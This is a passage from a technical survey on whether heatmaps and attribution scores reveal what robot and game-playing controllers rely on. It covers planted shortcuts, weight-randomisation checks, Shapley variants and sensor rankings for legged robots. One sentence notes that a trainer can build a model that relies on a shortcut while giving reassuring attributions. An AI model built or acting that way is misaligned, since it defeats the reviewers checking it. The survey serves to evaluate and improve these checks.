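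With a fixed camera, a point on the desk may have the same coordinates in every frame. It then adds a constant to the torque and carries no information about where the arm or the hole is. Relevance propagation still assigns it relevance, because it divides up the whole torque rather than the difference from a typical torque. Its Shapley value measured against average inputs would be zero. However, a new tablecloth could shift the filter's response to another place and change the constant.

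A heatmap cannot distinguish these cases, but an intervention test can. The tester keeps the robot, the objects and the camera in place, changes only the background, and measures how much the torques change. The tester then reruns the whole task to see whether that change affects the outcome. To check whether the controller uses something as a landmark, the tester can shift it in the image and see whether the hand misses by a corresponding distance. Simulators make such edits easy. For example, *Blackout vs. Freeze* (Suh, Han and colleagues, 2026) removed the robot or the objects from one camera's view while leaving the physics unchanged.

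In *Enhancing Visual Domain Robustness in Behaviour Cloning via Saliency-Guided Augmentation*, Zhuang, Wang and colleagues (2026) changed the background for controllers much like Kim and Choi's, with a spatial softmax and the robot's state as an additional input. They trained three types on human demonstrations: a feedforward network that uses only the current input, a recurrent network with a memory, and a diffusion policy, which generates actions by gradually removing noise from random ones. The table gives success rates in simulation with the original background and with new textures on the table, floor and walls.

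| Task | Feedforward | Recurrent | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift a cube | 97% → 0% | 97% → 0% | 100% → 86% |
| Move a can | 95% → 3% | 97% → 2% | 100% → 55% |
| Fit a nut on a peg | 62% → 0% | 66% → 0% | 93% → 1% |
| Hand over a hammer | 49% → 0% | 61% → 0% | 91% → 0% |

It is therefore safer to assume that this kind of controller, trained against a single background, has a hidden dependence on irrelevant parts of the image, though this isn't inevitable. In *End-to-End Training of Deep Visuomotor Policies*, training the whole network together moved feature points from the background to the objects, and the robot hung up a coat hanger in all 18 trials with visual distractors. *Rethinking Implicit Spatial Representation in Visuomotor Policy Learning* (2026) also found heatmaps concentrated on the object and the gripper in networks with this kind of pooling.

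Choosing the controller with the most sensible heatmap would not have solved the problem. In the hammer task, the feedforward network's heatmaps matched human expectations best, yet it succeeded in at most 5% of runs with new backgrounds, whichever training method Zhuang and colleagues used. Their own method blends random pictures into the parts of training images that score low on the heatmap. With it, the recurrent network succeeded in 20% of these runs and the diffusion policy in 58%, although their heatmaps were less intuitive. The feedforward network was also the worst at the original task, which explains part of the difference.

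Human expectations may also be a poor guide to what an arm needs to see. In *LIBERO-VPro* (2026), hiding the gripper hurt the performance of six recent models more than hiding the target object did. However, *What Makes Pre-Trained Visual Representations Successful for Robust Manipulation?* (2023) found that vision models whose internal attention outlined objects accurately tended to handle visual changes better. Attention maps may therefore help choose among many vision models, even if a plausible heatmap is weak evidence about a single finished controller.

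A more direct test is to change the background and measure how much the robot's planned actions change. Ding, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Time Partial Visual Evidence in World-Action Models*, did this with models that learn to predict both actions and future video. They re-rendered 100 simulated states with new table and wall textures. Across 13 training set-ups, models whose planned actions changed more tended to succeed less often on unseen backgrounds (correlation −0.97). With standard training, success fell from 74.9% on the original background to 7.6% on new ones. Hiding parts of the training images in every camera view raised success on new backgrounds to 58.1%. On a real two-armed robot, the standard model succeeded in 80.7% of trials on the original tabletop but only 0.7% on a blue one. The model trained on partly hidden images succeeded in 86.0% and 78.0%, respectively.

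The open-loop measurement predicted closed-loop success well and took a fraction of the effort of full runs. But all 13 versions belonged to one model family, and Ding and colleagues trained each only once, so engineers would have to determine how large a change in action is acceptable for each new robot.

### Marginal and causal Shapley values

Inputs from a robot's body are physically linked, which complicates attribution even without a camera. When an elbow bends, the hand moves, and both readings change. The Shapley value then depends on how the engineer fills in the missing inputs. Marginal Shapley values average over recorded values without regard to the known inputs. Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, propose using the values that the missing inputs would take if someone physically set the known ones. For a set *S* of known inputs, the two versions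 of the output are

$$u_{\text{marginal}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\big], \qquad u_{\text{causal}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X)\mid do(X_S = x_S)\big]$$

where $X_{\bar S}$ stands for the missing inputs and *do* marks a physical intervention.

Their simplest case can be applied to a robot. Suppose a controller receives the elbow angle and the height of the hand, both measured relative to their averages. It outputs twice the height in centimetres and ignores the angle. Each degree at the elbow raises the hand by half a centimetre on average. If the elbow is 10 degrees above its average and the hand is 6 centimetres above its average, the output is 12.

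The angle's marginal value is 0, because changing it alone never affects the output. For the causal value, setting the elbow to 10 degrees raises the expected height to 5 centimetres and the expected output to 10. The angle receives 10 and the height receives the remaining 2 if the angle comes first, but the height receives all 12 if it comes first. Averaging the two orders gives 5 for the angle and 7 for the height.

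| Method | Elbow angle | Hand height |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal Shapley values | 0 | 12 |
| Causal Shapley values, both orders | 5 | 7 |
| Causal Shapley values, cause always first | 10 | 2 |

Heskes and colleagues argue that marginal values are misleading because they leave out such indirect effects. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, had defended marginal values for explaining the algorithm itself. They distinguish a quantity in the world from the number someone feeds into the program, which can change without affecting the other inputs. They mainly criticized conditional Shapley values, which average only over plausible values. If two binary inputs are always equal and a program returns the first, conditional values give both inputs the same credit, although the program never uses the second.

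For an engineer, the choice of method depends on the fault under investigation. If the elbow sensor sticks, this controller's output does not change, which matches the marginal value of 0. If the elbow itself slips by 10 degrees, the hand moves and the output changes by 10 on average. In *Null importance*, Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) warn more generally against swapping or ranking methods that measure different kinds of importance.

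Remman, Strümke and Lekkas (2021), in *Causal versus Marginal Shapley Values for Robotic Lever Manipulation*, compared the two kinds of Shapley values on a real robot arm that moves a lever to a target angle. The arm's controller has eight inputs: three joint angles, the gripper opening, the horizontal and vertical distances to the lever, and the lever's current and target angles. For the causal version, they had to specify which inputs affect which. They put the target angle first, then the joint angles, then the gripper opening and the distances, and finally the lever's current angle.

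They examined three moments, when the robot was pushing, grasping and pulling the lever. Causal values generally gave more credit to the joint angles, while marginal values gave more to the distances. During the pull, the two distances accounted for over half of the total marginal credit for three of the four actions. The methods disagreed most at the grasp, where the lever's current angle ranked highest in importance by the marginal method and lowest overall by the causal one.

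Remman and colleagues call the lever's low causal value curious, since the robot needs to know where the lever is to grasp it. They suggest that the method credited some of the lever's effect to inputs earlier in the order. Their software also forced two known errors in the order. The target angle came before inputs it does not affect, and the joint angles were treated as affecting the gripper opening. Misplacing the target angle seems to have done little harm, as both methods gave it similar values.

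They conclude that causal explanations can agree better with human intuition. Such agreement is a weak reason to trust an explanation, because intuitive heatmaps predicted robustness poorly in the hammer task. The extra credit given to the joint angles also comes partly from the order the team chose. A more informative check would be to falsify the distance readings in simulation without moving the arm, and then to move the arm itself. The first test would show which readings the controller uses, and the second would show how physical changes affect the controller through those readings.

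The same relationships between inputs matter in formal verification. Engineers might want to prove that the gripper stays closed throughout a pull for every arm position in a given range. A verifier that receives a separate range for each input also checks impossible combinations, such as a folded arm's joint angles paired with distances that only an extended arm could produce, and may return one as a counterexample. Adding the equations that relate joint angles to hand position rules these combinations out but makes the proof harder to compute.

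## Experiments in which the right attribution is known in advance

Kim and Choi could not compare their relevance scores with true values, because nobody knows exactly what a trained network relies on. Experimenters can avoid this problem by building a shortcut into the training data and confirming that the network uses it. They then know what a good attribution method should find. Most such experiments use video games or image classifiers, which are easier to train and alter than robots.

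### Hint pixels in Atari games

The most favourable result comes from Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*. They trained networks to play Pong, Breakout and Space Invaders by copying the moves of an expert network. For some networks, a row of pixels at the top of each frame encoded the expert's most likely move, so the network could copy the move without using the rest of the frame. For the control networks, those pixels had random values. After three million frames, all the networks scored at or above human level, and the team couldn't tell the networks given hints from the controls by watching them play.

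Their heatmap method blurs a small patch of the image and measures how much the outputs change. If the network gives action *a* the raw score $z_a$ before the blur and $z'_a$ after it, the heatmap value for that patch is

$$S = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_a (z_a - z'_a)^2$$

Unlike a grey square, blurring removes detail without adding a new object. In all three games, the heatmaps clearly separated the cheating agents from the controls. This is good evidence for the method, but it is not very surprising, because blurring the hint is almost an intervention test.

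The team also showed 31 students videos of a cheating network and a control network playing Breakout, first without heatmaps and then with them. Without heatmaps, 11 students thought the control network had the more robust strategy. With heatmaps, 18 thought so, while 8 chose the cheating network and 5 could not tell. When asked what the cheating network mainly used, 68% of the students named the ball before seeing the heatmaps, and 68% named the hint pixels afterward.

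The students had an easier task than an engineer validating a controller. They compared a network that relied on the hints with one that did not, whereas an engineer usually has one controller and no sound version to compare it with. The hints also sat in a fixed place and had no role in the game, so a highlight there looked odd. Some of the improvement may have come from watching the same videos again, because everyone saw the heatmaps second.

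### Randomising a network's weights

A heatmap can look convincing even if it has little to do with the network. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and recomputed the heatmaps at each stage. This destroys what the network has learned, so a heatmap that explains the learned behaviour should change. They also trained networks on shuffled labels. These networks memorised over 95% of their training images but could only guess on new ones, and their heatmaps should differ from those of properly trained networks.

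Plain gradients and GradCAM, which weights the feature maps of the last convolutional layer by their gradients, passed both tests. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative values during the backward pass, failed. Its heatmaps hardly changed when every weight was random, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, a standard image filter that involves no trained model.

The signs of the integrated gradients scores became random almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, but the map of scores still showed the outline of the object. This happened because, with a black baseline, each score is the pixel's brightness multiplied by an average gradient. Black pixels always score zero, so a white digit on a black background remains visible whatever the weights are. A bright lane line on dark asphalt would remain visible for the same reason.

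NVIDIA's heatmap method for PilotNet would fail the first stage of the weight test because it leaves out the fully connected layers. Yet when the NVIDIA team shifted the regions it highlighted, they found that those regions did control the steering. A method can therefore highlight the right regions in a well-trained network and still be useless for detecting a badly trained one.

The choice of images also affects the result. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) put several objects in each image and trained networks to label only one of them. Guided backpropagation then passed the sanity check, because its heatmaps highlighted the object that determined the label and looked different from those of a random network. With one object per image, an edge detector and a good explanation may highlight much the same pixels. Cluttered scenes are therefore a more informative test, and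 most robots work in them.

In *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, Huber, Limmer and André (2021) ran the weight test on four game-playing networks, using 1,000 situations from each game and five heatmap methods that alter parts of the image. Most methods passed, but the method from the hint-pixel experiment depended little on the weights of the output layer, which turn the network's internal features into scores for each action. This was because it adds up changes over all actions. If a blur lowers two raw scores from 3 and 1 to 2 and 0, the heatmap value is 1, although the probabilities of the two actions stay the same. Counting only the chosen action made the heatmaps depend much more on the learned weights.

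Huber and colleagues also started from a fully obscured image and uncovered it piece by piece, beginning with the pixels that the heatmap ranked highest. If the ranking is right, the network's output should recover quickly. One of the methods they tested on Pac-Man makes heatmaps by covering patches of the image in black. When black also hid the pixels not yet uncovered, its heatmaps scored 3.08 on a measure of recovery, compared with 0.53 for random heatmaps. When random noise hid those pixels, its heatmaps scored 0.54, which was worse than the 0.85 for random heatmaps. When the method used grey patches instead, its heatmaps scored 2.98 with noise hiding the pixels, but did about as badly as random heatmaps with black hiding them.

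These heatmaps measure sensitivity to one kind of disturbance. The engineer should choose one the robot could encounter, such as glare or a dirty lens, because a high score for black squares may be a poor guide to the effect of either.

### Testing what heatmaps suggest about game agents

People usually want to learn more from a heatmap than which pixels matter. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) collected 46 claims about game-playing networks from 11 papers that cited heatmaps as evidence. Forty of the claims proposed an explanation of the networks' behaviour, and only three came with further experimental evidence. Some were too vague to test, such as the claim that a network had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy.

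Atrey and colleagues turned three such readings into hypotheses and tested each one with three kinds of heatmap. They used a version of the games where they could change the situation itself, such as an enemy's position, and not just the pixels.

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball to knock out bricks, and strong players open a tunnel through them. Heatmaps often highlight the tunnel, which suggests that the network has learned to aim at tunnels. If so, the highlight should follow the tunnel when it moves. When researchers shifted the bricks sideways, the highlight weakened for shifts in one direction and strengthened for shifts in the other. Moving the ball and paddle as well did not restore the pattern. The highlight depended on where the tunnel was, so the network had not learned a general rule about tunnels.

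In Amidar, a maze game, the heatmaps highlighted the displayed score about as strongly as the player. Freezing the score, making it count down, resetting it and replacing it with random numbers each changed how well the network played over the first 1,000 steps, usually because the player died early. But the highlight on the score stayed almost the same, and changes in its strength correlated only weakly with changes in reward (0.04 to 0.27).

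The heatmaps partly succeeded in the Amidar test. They highlighted the score, which a player has no need to look at, and the interventions confirmed that the network depended on it. An engineer would want to know about that dependence, but the heatmaps did not show how the network used the score or when changing it would severely harm its play.

The remaining hypothesis was that the network identifies nearby enemies in Amidar, since enemies seemed to be highlighted as they approached. Measurements over 1,000 frames showed no consistent relationship between an enemy's distance and how strongly it was highlighted. Moving the enemies closer or further away also had almost no effect on the highlighting, with correlations between −0.06 and 0.04. A simple plot of the recorded data would have been enough to show that the apparent pattern wasn't real.

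Atrey and colleagues conclude that heatmaps are useful for suggesting hypotheses but not for confirming them. Six years later, *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still described the use of heatmaps on such networks as mainly exploratory. Engineers can often run the same kind of test on robot controllers in simulation, by moving an obstacle and rerunning the controller from the same state.

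### Shortcuts that nobody pointed out

Before deployment, an engineer usually doesn't know which shortcut to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied this situation using hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. They planted one of three cues in the training images of a single category: a small text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. They counted a network as faulty only if adding the cue to other images made the network assign more than 85% of them to that category, and as sound if it assigned less than 10%.

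They then compared each heatmap with an ideal one that highlighted only the cue, on a scale where identical images score 1 and two random images score close to 0. For the tag on hand X-rays, the heatmaps of faulty networks scored between 0.65 and 0.81, so they did highlight the tag. But the heatmaps of sound networks also scored between 0.46 and 0.61 on tagged images, even though those networks ignored the tag. With the dog photographs, plain gradients scored 0.71 for the faulty network and 0.76 for the sound one, wrongly suggesting that the sound network relied on the cue slightly more. None of the methods reliably found the blurred background.

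The false alarms may occur because a text tag has sharp edges and some heatmaps closely resemble the output of edge detectors. The orange vests in a warehouse are similarly conspicuous. A highlighted vest would be a reason to film people in other clothes, but it wouldn't prove that the robot depends on vests.

The team also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a machine-learning model before. The team warned only some participants about possible shortcuts. The table gives the median ratings.

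| Shown with the predictions | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heatmap | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Concept scores measure how strongly the output responds to a concept named in advance, such as stripes. Only participants who had both these scores and a warning rejected the faulty model. Even without a warning, heatmaps lowered its median rating by a point, to 3, but that is the middle of the scale, and a faulty model could still pass a review with that rating.

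*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) compares explanations from models with and without a shortcut, and argues that some explanations may reveal unknown shortcuts after all. In practice, an engineer who doesn't know what the shortcut is cannot easily train a second controller without it for comparison.

In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) trained four networks on Ms. Pac-Man with different rewards: for eating dots, for eating energy pills and ghosts, for surviving, and for losing a life as fast as possible. They showed 100 people a game situation with an explanation of the network's decision and asked which of the four goals the network was pursuing. Random guessing would be correct 25% of the time.

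| Explanation | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Video of the network in a similar situation during training | 53.0% |
| Forecast of the rewards over the next 40 steps | 34.9% |
| Description of the next action in words | 28.7% |
| Heatmap | 22.5% |

For all four goals, the most common answer from people who saw heatmaps was wrong. When the network was trying to lose a life, 37 of 100 answers said that it was eating dots. Participants were also often overconfident, and how easy they found an explanation did not predict how well they did. The comparison puts heatmaps at some disadvantage, because they explain only the next action and a goal becomes apparent only over many actions. But the result matters for robots trained on rewards. If an engineer suspects that one has learned to score well without doing its job, watching more of its behaviour is likely to help more than a heatmap.

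Someone who controls the training can also build a model that relies on a shortcut and still gives reassuring attributions.

### A theorem about what scores can reveal

Better heatmaps would not solve all these problems. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) considers a user who wants to know how a model's output responds when one input changes slightly. The user must choose between two candidate answers, for instance that the output rises or that it falls, using only the attribution scores.

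The theorem covers every method that is complete and linear. Completeness has the same meaning as before, but if there are several baselines, the reference is the model's average output over them. Linearity means that if a model is a sum of functions that each take a single input, each input gets the score it would get from its own function. Integrated gradients and the Shapley value have both properties.

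There are two assumptions. The input must be able to vary continuously around its actual value, and some of the baseline must lie outside the range of changes that the user asks about. The class of possible models must also be rich enough to combine the behaviour in question inside that range with a function made of straight pieces outside it. ReLU networks of moderate size can do this when the behaviour inside the range also consists of straight pieces. Under these assumptions, any rule for choosing an answer from the scores satisfies

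$$\text{true-positive rate} + \text{true-negative rate} \le 1$$

where both rates are for the worst case among all the models that fit each answer. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 + 0.5, which already reaches the limit.

The idea of the proof is that a model can behave in any way near the actual input and make up the difference elsewhere. Take a model that uses only input *j*. Linearity lets us treat it as a function of that input alone, and completeness then fixes its score:

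$$\phi_j = f(x_j) - \mathbb{E}\big[f(X_j)\big]$$

where $X_j$ stands for the baseline values. Since some of these lie outside the range in question, we can change *f* there until the score takes any value we like, without changing the behaviour the user asked about.

Suppose the baseline is 0 and the actual input is 1. One controller returns its input unchanged. The other's output rises from 0 to 2 as the input goes from 0 to 0.5, then falls steadily and passes through 1 when the input is 1. Both outputs go from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual input, so the controllers get the same score of 1. But a small increase in the actual input raises the first output and lowers the second. The plain gradient distinguishes the two controllers, since it is 1 for the first and −2 for the second.

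The theorem is about the worst case, and attribution might work better on trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on five tabular datasets and three image datasets, training ten networks on each. They varied one input by up to 10% of its range to find the right answer, then tried to predict that answer from the attribution scores. Integrated gradients and Shapley values did about as well as guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients and similar local methods sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images. However, the image tests varied single pixels, and a roboticist would normally ask about a whole object.

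*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) supports the same conclusion with a test on a language model. It compared scores for 116 internal features with the effects of changing those features directly. With a linear readout, Shapley values and integrated gradients correlated moderately with the size of the effects (0.256) but not with their direction (−0.054). A positive score is therefore poor evidence that increasing an input will increase the output.

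Despite the theorem, these scores still divide up the difference between the actual output and the output at the baseline. An engineer who chose a baseline to explain a particular failure is asking about that difference. Because of the theorem, though, a score of zero alone does not show that a controller ignores an input.

Strongly correlated inputs cause a separate problem. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete (ranking every pair). For example, two equally good controllers might rely on different inputs, one on the elbow angle and the other on the height of the hand, which rises with it. A faithful ranking has to put a different input first for each controller, so it can change whenever engineers retrain. To keep it stable, they would have to accept a tie or an unfaithful ranking. Robots have many correlated sensors,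 so a ranking from one training run may not hold for the next.

### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then running the model on many changed inputs to answer it. They prove how many runs are enough in a simple case. Suppose the output cannot change faster than a slope *L*, and the user wants to know whether varying one input over a range of width δ ever changes the output by at least ε. If it does, the output must also differ from its original value at every point closer than ε/*L* to where the change reaches ε. Away from the ends of the range, those points form a stretch at least 2ε/*L* wide. A random value of the input lands in that stretch with probability at least 2ε/(*L*δ), so *n* random values detect the effect with probability

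$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^{n}$$

Each run has a 5% chance of detecting the smallest effect of interest if that effect is 0.01, the input range is 0.4 units, and the output changes by at most 1 unit per unit of input. Doing 59 runs therefore gives a 95% chance of detecting it, as in the random tests of the braking robot. An effect at the end of the range may appear over a stretch of inputs only half as wide, so detecting it could take about twice as many runs. If the input has no effect, the test never raises a false alarm.

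The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs that can vary together. For ten inputs, such as the pixels of a small watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that roughly 20,000 runs are enough to detect a 1% change in the output more than 90% of the time, when each input varies by 5%. Testing every combination of pixels in a camera image is therefore infeasible. An engineer can still test something narrower, such as whether the steering changes when a banner takes on any shade between white and dark blue. That test has one variable and needs only a few dozen simulated images.

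This works best when something else, such as a heatmap, has already suggested the question. Engineers seldom know a useful value of *L* for a large network, so a clean set of random runs supports only a statistical claim about the distribution the values were drawn from. If the network is small enough, formal verification can replace the random runs with a proof that no value in the range changes the output by more than ε.

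### Planted faults in robot controllers

The numerical results from games and X-rays do not apply directly to robots, but several of the reasons behind them do. Integrated gradients attributions reflect image brightness whether the model outputs a dog breed or a torque. The theorem requires continuous inputs and flexible models, and robot controllers usually have both. There is also no obvious reason people would spot an unknown shortcut more easily in a warehouse than in an X-ray. However, many robot controllers use only a few dozen sensor readings, which engineers can vary one at a time.

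Researchers have also planted shortcuts in robot controllers. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) studies vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot actions. During training, a visual cue always matched the instruction. In the test, the cue and the instruction pointed to different tasks, and the standard model followed the cue. This test measures reliance on the shortcut directly. Because the model's fault is known, researchers can also use the model to try out attribution methods.

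Without a known fault, researchers have to judge a method by less direct evidence. In *Embodied Interpretability*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) blur random parts of a robot's camera images and score each region by the average change in the robot's action when that region is blurred. They then calculate the share of the highest-scoring regions that belong to the background, reflections or irrelevant objects. They report that this share predicts how well a model performs in new conditions. This result is useful, but it does not establish that each heatmap of scores is right.

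Suppose a known-answer test uses an image with two regions, each blurred independently at random in half of the runs. Blurring the left region changes the robot's action by 1, and blurring the right region has no effect. If a region's score is the average change in the action over the runs where it is blurred, the left region scores 1 and the right region scores 0.5, because the left one is also blurred in half of those runs. The ranking is correct, but a third of the total score goes to a region that the robot ignores. Concentrating on the highest-scoring regions, as Zhang and colleagues do, reduces this error. In this example, subtracting the average change over the runs where the region stayed sharp would remove it.

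Background highlights in large models can also come from the way vision transformers store information. These networks, which process images in many of the models, are known to store information about the whole scene in patches that have little content of their own. *GRAF-VLA* (2026) found high scores on apparently uninformative patches and attributes them to this behavior. A highlight on a blank wall might therefore mean that the model uses that patch for storage, not that it depends on the wall. Repainting the wall in simulation would help distinguish the two, since a model that only stores information there should act much as before.

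Engineers can also vary the strength of a planted fault. *Hide and Seek* (2026) describes a test for image classifiers in which a coloured block marks the category in 0% to 100% of the training images, in steps of 10%. For a robot arm, engineers could train several controllers, each with a coloured sticker beside the target object in a larger share of the demonstrations. They could then move the sticker to measure how much each controller relies on it, and record how strong that reliance must be before the heatmap shows it.

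## A four-legged robot: ranking its sensors and retraining on the top ones

A legged robot can walk without a camera, using a few dozen readings of its own joints and body. Its designers have to decide which sensors to fit, and its testers which sensor faults to try first. In *Identifying Important Sensory Feedback for Learning Locomotion Skills*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2023) worked entirely in simulation. They used attribution to rank the inputs of controllers for the A1, a four-legged robot the size of a small dog, then trained new controllers on the top-ranked inputs alone.

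The team used reinforcement learning to train networks for three skills: getting up after a fall (balance recovery), trotting and bounding. Each network receives 64 numbers in nine groups 25 times a second and outputs a target angle for each of the 12 leg joints. The "base" in the table is the robot's trunk.

| Input group | Channels | Source on a real robot | Retrained controllers that kept it |
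|---|---|---|---|
| Joint positions | 12 | Joint encoders | All three |
| Gravity vector (which way is down) | 3 | Inertial sensor | All three |
| Base linear velocity | 3 | Estimate from leg motion and inertial sensor | Trotting, bounding |
| Base angular velocity | 3 | Inertial sensor | Bounding |
| Joint velocities | 12 | Joint encoders | None |
| Joint torques | 12 | Torque sensors | None |
| Foot positions | 12 | Calculation from joint angles | None |
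| Foot contact | 4 | Force sensors in the feet | None |
| Base position | 3 | Estimate from camera and inertial sensor | None |

### From integrated gradients to a percentage

Integrated gradients gives each input a score for one output at one moment. Yu and colleagues combined these scores into a single percentage per group. They set the baseline to zero for every input and approximated the integral with 25 steps. If $\mathrm{IG}_{ij}(t)$ is the score of channel *i* for joint *j* at time *t*, the channel's total score at that moment is

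$$G_i(t) = \sum_{j=1}^{12} \big|\mathrm{IG}_{ij}(t)\big|$$

They then subtracted the average score $\bar G$ over all channels and times, replaced negative results with zero, added up each channel's scores over the run, and averaged over the $h_o$ channels in group *o*:

$$I_o = \frac{1}{h_o}\sum_{i \in o}\sum_t \max\big(0,\; G_i(t) - \bar G\big)$$

The group's percentage is $I_o$ divided by the total for all nine groups.

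Taking absolute values prevents a channel's effects on different joints from cancelling out, as happened with the robot arm whose unit scored −3 at the elbow and +3 at the shoulder. But it discards the direction of each effect, and the scores no longer add up to the change in the output. With the baseline at the obstacle, the braking robot's speed scored 2 and its distance −1, for a braking force of 1. Absolute values turn these scores into 2 and 1, so distance appears to increase the braking force when it reduced it. Subtracting the average of 1.5 then leaves 0.5 for speed and nothing for distance, or 100% and 0%. A low percentage in this ranking therefore doesn't mean the controller ignores that input.

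The zero baseline is also awkward for this robot, which can never be in the all-zero state. The gravity vector always has a length of 1, and the A1's knee angle ranges from 52.5 to 154.5 degrees. A knee that stays near 90 degrees throughout a run could score highly because its angle is far from zero, even though a nearly constant angle gives the network very little information.

### The ranking and the gait clock

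Joint positions, the gravity vector, and base linear and angular velocity together accounted for about 80% of the importance. Yu and colleagues analysed 12 separately trained controllers for each gait and found this result fairly stable. The same inputs ranked highest on ground with bumps of up to 3 centimetres and at gait frequencies of 1, 2 and 5 cycles per second. During balance recovery, the most important input changed from the gravity vector while the robot was rolling over to joint positions while it was standing up.

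The trotting and bounding controllers also received a clock signal, two numbers that indicate the current point in the gait cycle. Yu and colleagues left it out of the ranking because it isn't sensory feedback. When they included it, it accounted for 28% of the importance in trotting and 38% in bounding, more than any sensor group. The top four groups' share then falls from 80% to roughly 58% in trotting and 50% in bounding.

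The clock may also explain why foot contact ranked low. Nearly half the weight in the gait training reward was for putting the feet down on schedule, so on firm ground the clock already indicates when each foot should be touching. Yu and colleagues found that the clock and contact signals were correlated, and note that they did not study soft or muddy ground. The low ranking is therefore not a good reason to skip the contact sensors when testing a robot that has to work in mud.

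### Training new controllers on the top-ranked inputs

The controllers retrained on the key inputs reached 94.7% of full-input performance on balance recovery, 99.1% on trotting and 93.7% on bounding. Each figure averages five measures, which for the gaits are forward speed, heading, body height, body orientation and joint torque. A robot that stood still at the right height would therefore score about 60%. Forward speed alone is more informative. Controllers trained only on the five low-ranked groups reached 11.7% of full-input speed in trotting and 5.9% in bounding.

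For balance recovery, however, a controller trained on the low-ranked inputs did about as well as one trained on all the inputs, although training succeeded much less often. Foot positions follow from joint angles, so the low-ranked groups contain much of the same information as the top ones. Causal Shapley values are meant to account for these physical links.

Different starting poses also confound the comparison. The full-input controllers began each training run in a random pose, while the key-input controllers began in one of four to six poses the researchers had designed for the skill. Better starting poses could have made up for missing inputs. The supplement includes learning curves for key inputs with random poses, but the performance percentages do not cover that combination.

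Later work on hardware supports using such rankings for design. In *Toward Understanding Key Estimation in Learning Robust Humanoid Locomotion* (2024), Wang, Wei and colleagues applied the same formula to quantities that a humanoid robot's controller estimates for itself. Linear velocity received 84.5% of the importance. They then trained six variants and tested each on real stairs 20 times. The four that estimated velocity succeeded in 70% to 80% of trials, compared with 10% and 25% for the two that didn't. *Acrobotics* (2025) retrained a four-legged robot without each input in turn and also found that linear velocity and joint positions were among the most important. So was the previous action, which was not among the A1's inputs.

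### Retraining without a sensor and losing one in use

Retraining produces a new controller, so it can show which inputs are enough to learn a skill, but not what the original controller does when a sensor fails. Suppose two encoders always give the same angle and a controller uses their average. A controller retrained with only one of them would work just as well. But if one encoder sticks at zero, the original controller acts on half the true angle.

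The inference does work in one direction. If retraining without an input finds no controller that walks, the original controller should not be able to walk with that input stuck at a constant value either, provided the training searched well. This is because a network with a stuck input is equivalent to a smaller network without that input, which retraining could have found.

That condition is hard to guarantee. In *SCDP* (2026), Carroll, Peng and colleagues trained humanoid controllers with and without a pelvis velocity reading. Controllers trained only to copy an expert recovered from pushes in 70.1% of trials with the reading and 5.0% without it. Training the network to predict the whole body's motion from its sensor history raised recovery without the reading to 99.8%. The 5.0% rate was therefore due to the training method rather than a physical need for the sensor.

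Even highly ranked inputs may be replaceable. In *Blind Dexterity*, Bhatt, Kaidanov and colleagues (2026) retrained a humanoid to walk without its inertial sensor, which supplies both the gravity vector and angular velocity. Without the sensor, the robot survived 90.4% of simulated runs, compared with 96.1% with it, and it also recovered from pushes on real hardware. The network could infer the forces on the legs from the difference between commanded and measured joint angles.

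A controller can also depend on a sensor it doesn't need. *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks* (2023) describes a simulated controller that was highly sensitive to an uninformative sensor. A version trained with noise on that sensor learned to ignore it. In *Why Does Sensor Depth Fail Learned Manipulation Policies?* (2026), robot arms trained on complete depth images then received images with the gaps a real depth camera leaves. With two of three image encoders, their success rate was 14.2 and 27.1 percentage points lower than that of arms trained without depth.

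Peri, Pandit and colleagues (2024) give the clearest demonstration on a walking robot in *Simple Masked Training Strategies Yield Control Policies That Are Robust to Sensor Failure*. They tested two controllers on Cassie, a real two-legged robot, with joint encoders set to zero. One controller had standard training, and the other had trained with randomly chosen sensors switched off. The table gives the time each took to walk 2.4 metres, which should take 9.7 seconds at the commanded speed.

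| Encoder reading zero | Standard training | Training with sensors switched off |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.0 s | 10.1 s |
| Left tarsus (lower leg) | 12.0 s | 7.8 s |
| Left shin | Failed to walk | 9.3 s |
| All four shin and tarsus encoders | Failed to walk | 7.7 s |

Each time is an average of only two trials, but the contrast is large. Cassie can walk without any of these four encoders, yet losing one of them stopped the standard controller. The second controller received a signal indicating which sensors had failed, an advantage that a robot may not have in use.

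### A sensor-failure test for the A1

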